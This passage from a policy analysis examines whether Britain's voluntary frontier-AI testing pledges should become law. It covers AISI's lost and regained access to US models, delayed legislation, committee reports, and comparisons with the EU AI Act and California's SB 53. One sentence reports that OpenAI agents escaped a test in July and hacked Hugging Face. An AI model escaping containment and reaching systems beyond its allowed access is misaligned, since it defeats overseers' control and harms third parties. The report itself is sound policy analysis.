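| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not established | Kelly links them to the US request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested by 1 December; access before release not established | AISI |

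### Is a company to blame when its home government asks it to wait?

An American company that keeps a model from AISI because American officials want to test it first is not breaking the Seoul commitments. Clause I gives the company's home government a say in whether AISI is an appropriate tester, so the company is following the order of priority that the text suggests.

An American review of American models also fits the Bletchley statement well. If anyone had an obligation to Britain under that statement, the US government did, as one of the governments that planned to share test results with countries where a model would be on sale. That plan hardly applies to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. It does apply to models such as Opus 5.5, but the reports on the September request do not cover whether the US government shared any results with Britain.

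Anthropic fell short of what ministers had described to the public, even if an American request explains why AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. Sunak had described governments testing new models before release, and he mentioned no exception for models that another government wanted to see first.

Anthropic can say in partial defence that it never released Mythos 5.1 to the public. When British parliamentarians criticised Google in 2025, they asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and by that standard Mythos 5.1 had not been deployed. But outside organisations were using it, and AISI exists partly to warn the British government about abilities like these before they spread.

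How much blame Anthropic deserves depends on whether American officials had already asked it to wait. It released Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before Politico reported the request. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, and the American official's remark about "every new frontier model" also implies that the policy predated the news. However, AISI was testing Astra that same week, under the same administration. Anthropic was probably following American officials' wishes, but no one has confirmed this on the record.

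A company is also free to refuse a request, at least formally, though Anthropic might understandably not have felt free after losing the use of two models for nearly three weeks in June. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic didn't explain itself. In June OpenAI had said publicly that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and that it disliked the arrangement. If Anthropic left AISI out for a similar reason, it could have said so in a sentence or two in September. Under clause VIII of the Seoul commitments, it had promised to explain how governments take part in assessing its models.

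## Why are the pledges still not legally binding?

The pledges are still voluntary because the British government has not passed the law it promised. In January 2025 it said it would bring in binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but as of November 2026 Britain had no legislation on frontier AI safety.

People who call for binding rules can mean quite different things. A law could give a government any of four powers:

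- to obtain a model from the company that built it
- to require a test before release
- to require the company to publish the results
- to stop the release

A government could have the power to obtain models without the power to stop their release, in which case AISI might find a dangerous flaw but be unable to prevent the launch. A company might meet a legal duty to test by using its own staff, and a duty to publish would not give AISI access to the model.

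The Bletchley and Seoul texts give governments none of the four powers. In the firmest promise, companies agree to hold back a model that no safeguard makes safe enough, but each company judges for itself whether its thresholds are met. When Google concluded in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet dangerous, the commitments gave no outside body the authority to overrule it. AISI has no power of its own to compel companies to share models, and only legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

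### What happened to the promised law?

In May 2024 the chair of the Commons science committee, Greg Clark, told Computer Weekly that the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed. The new Labour government went further in its January 2025 reply to the committee, saying that AI-specific legislation was necessary. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government said it would "shortly" consult on binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and would also put AISI on a statutory footing.

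The promise about AISI was weaker than it sounds, because the government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. A statute could make AISI harder for a later government to close without giving it the power to demand access to models.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The narrower bill would have required companies to hand over models to AISI for testing. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the consultation would start and whether the government would mandate pre-deployment testing (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

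Ministers had meanwhile settled on regulating AI mainly where it is used instead. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark, in an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. She did not mention powers for AISI. In April 2026 another MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, and Narayan gave much the same reply. A month later an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient. The minister, quoted by Westminster Brief, pointed to point-of-use rules and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

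Regulating at the point of use means, for example, that the medicines regulator supervises AI in medical devices and the financial regulator supervises AI in lending. This works reasonably well when the user is a hospital or a bank. It does little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to help make a biological weapon, because no regulator supervises that person, who can start on the day of release. Ministers' wording covers only "most" AI systems, which leaves room for an exception for the few frontier models.

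Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate government action on AI, although its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress.

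In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But around the same time he told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan was right, his argument has little to do with testing, because American companies built the models AISI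 has had trouble getting, and British limits on training do not stop people in Britain from using those models.

On 12 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry develop best practice that might later inform formal standards. AISI does not make law, so the statement describes its own role and does not rule out legislation. The statement came the day after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained access to American models, a poor moment to threaten the companies with compulsion.

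### The ten gaps

Byrne's committee took a much firmer view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several closely match the missing powers: AISI has no statutory right of access to models, companies need not show evidence of safety before release, nobody independently verifies their safety claims, and the government cannot restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted mandatory incident reporting, which would make companies disclose some of what they know, though this is different from publishing test results.

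The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and credited voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But it objected that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wrote that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. This directly challenges the Seoul arrangement, in which each company decides how much risk is too much.

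The committee did not think powers over testing alone would be enough. It suggested that Britain might also need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for AI on 30 November. Humans should stay in control, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be a force for good. The experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Independent verification is closer than anything in the Seoul text to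 what Sunak described in 2023, but it is unclear from the principle alone whether a company could turn the experts away.

Within days, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed another voluntary pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The companies promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The White House made its own agreement with developers in September and has given them until 31 December to arrange third-party evaluation. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them.

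### Would compulsion work better than goodwill?

The best argument for keeping the pledges voluntary is that companies have given AISI a lot of access out of goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI let it test models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A company that is only obeying the law might do the minimum and provide a model just a few days before launch, with its filters on and no engineers to answer questions. This is a real risk, but a well-written law could specify the kind of access AISI needs, and companies could still choose to offer more.

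Rules might also become outdated quickly. A law passed in 2024 would probably have focused on tests before public release, but by October 2026 AISI was warning that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The business committee accepted that regulation would have to become more flexible. Parliament could solve much of this problem by writing the right of access into law and letting AISI decide what to test and when.

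Ministers also want to stay close to the United States, and the events of 2026 can support arguments for and against this. At a July hearing of Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne said that the United States had "delayed our access" to some advanced models in recent weeks and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence. Narayan answered that Britain should build "leverage" by securing enough chips, buying them from more than one supplier, and becoming strong in selected fields, including AI safety. The theory seems to be that other countries will share models with a country they need.

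That may be right in the long run, but Narayan was talking about leverage over the next five years, and the White House made its request to withhold models only two months after the hearing. On the other hand, the White House reportedly changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it privately, which might have been harder if Britain had been threatening American companies with fines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption could have been longer.

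Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose working around the problem by making AISI less dependent on early access. It could help British testing firms grow and do more research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. Both seem worthwhile, but neither would show the government what an unreleased model can do.

One argument for a law is that a company or a foreign government can withdraw voluntary access at any time, as happened in 2026. Another is that AISI can only advise, even with perfect access. OpenAI fixed the flaws that AISI found in GPT-5, but no British law would have stopped it from launching the model without fixing them.

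### Would a British law have secured access in September 2026?

A British law would probably not make the pledges binding for Claude Mythos 5.1, and would perhaps do so for the other models only after a delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. How much this matters depends on the kind of law Britain passes.

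Britain could require an AISI test before a company sells a model there. Such a law would have a precedent, since the EU already applies its AI rules to foreign companies that sell in the EU. But it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released that model only to American organisations.

It could have covered the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. If the White House had already made its request, the companies would have had to refuse it, ask for an exception, or launch later in Britain than elsewhere. A later British launch seems most likely because it would have satisfied both governments. American officials could have finished their review first, and AISI could then have tested the models before their British release.

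Making testing a condition of sale in Britain would have delayed access by perhaps several weeks for British users, including the people who use these models to defend computer networks. The protection would also have been incomplete, because a hacker in another country could use an untested model against a British hospital even if the model was not on sale in Britain. A condition of sale can also do little about models with published weights, which anyone can download from abroad.

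Alternatively, Parliament could give AISI the power to order a company to provide a model, even if the model is kept abroad and not sold in Britain. This would have covered Mythos 5.1, but Britain could enforce the order only against what the company has in Britain, such as offices, staff and revenue. If the US government had responded with export controls, as it did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not have obeyed both countries and would almost certainly have obeyed the United States. An order would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its parent company is also American.

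However, the September request was not a legal order, and a British duty would have given the companies a stronger reason to question it. A company that agrees to such a request now breaks no law anywhere. Britain could also require any company that sells a frontier model there to state publicly whether AISI tested it before release, and if not, why not. Britain would not need American permission to do this, and the companies' statements would have answered most of the open questions about September.

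### What do EU and Californian law require?

Both the EU and California have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law, but neither makes government testing before release compulsory.

| Power | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | The European Commission can demand access to evaluate it | None |
| Require a test before release | The developer must evaluate the model; no government test is compulsory | The developer must follow its own published safety framework; no government test is compulsory |
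| Require publication of results | Results go mainly to the regulator | The developer must publish a summary by the time of release |
| Stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |

The EU AI Act comes closer to giving a government all four powers. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough or when investigating systemic risks. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission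 to start enforcing these rules in August 2026. But a company can launch a model without waiting for the Commission to examine it, so these powers are more useful for dealing with a dangerous model after release than for catching it beforehand.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, much as they promised to do at Seoul. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026),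 argues that much still depends on how the state carries out the law, and that its choices will affect AI policy elsewhere.

Even so, SB 53 sets a deadline for safety reports, which the Seoul text does not. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would have struggled to defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law also counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to a third party for use, which appears to cover limited releases like that of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would then have had to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but could still have left AISI out.
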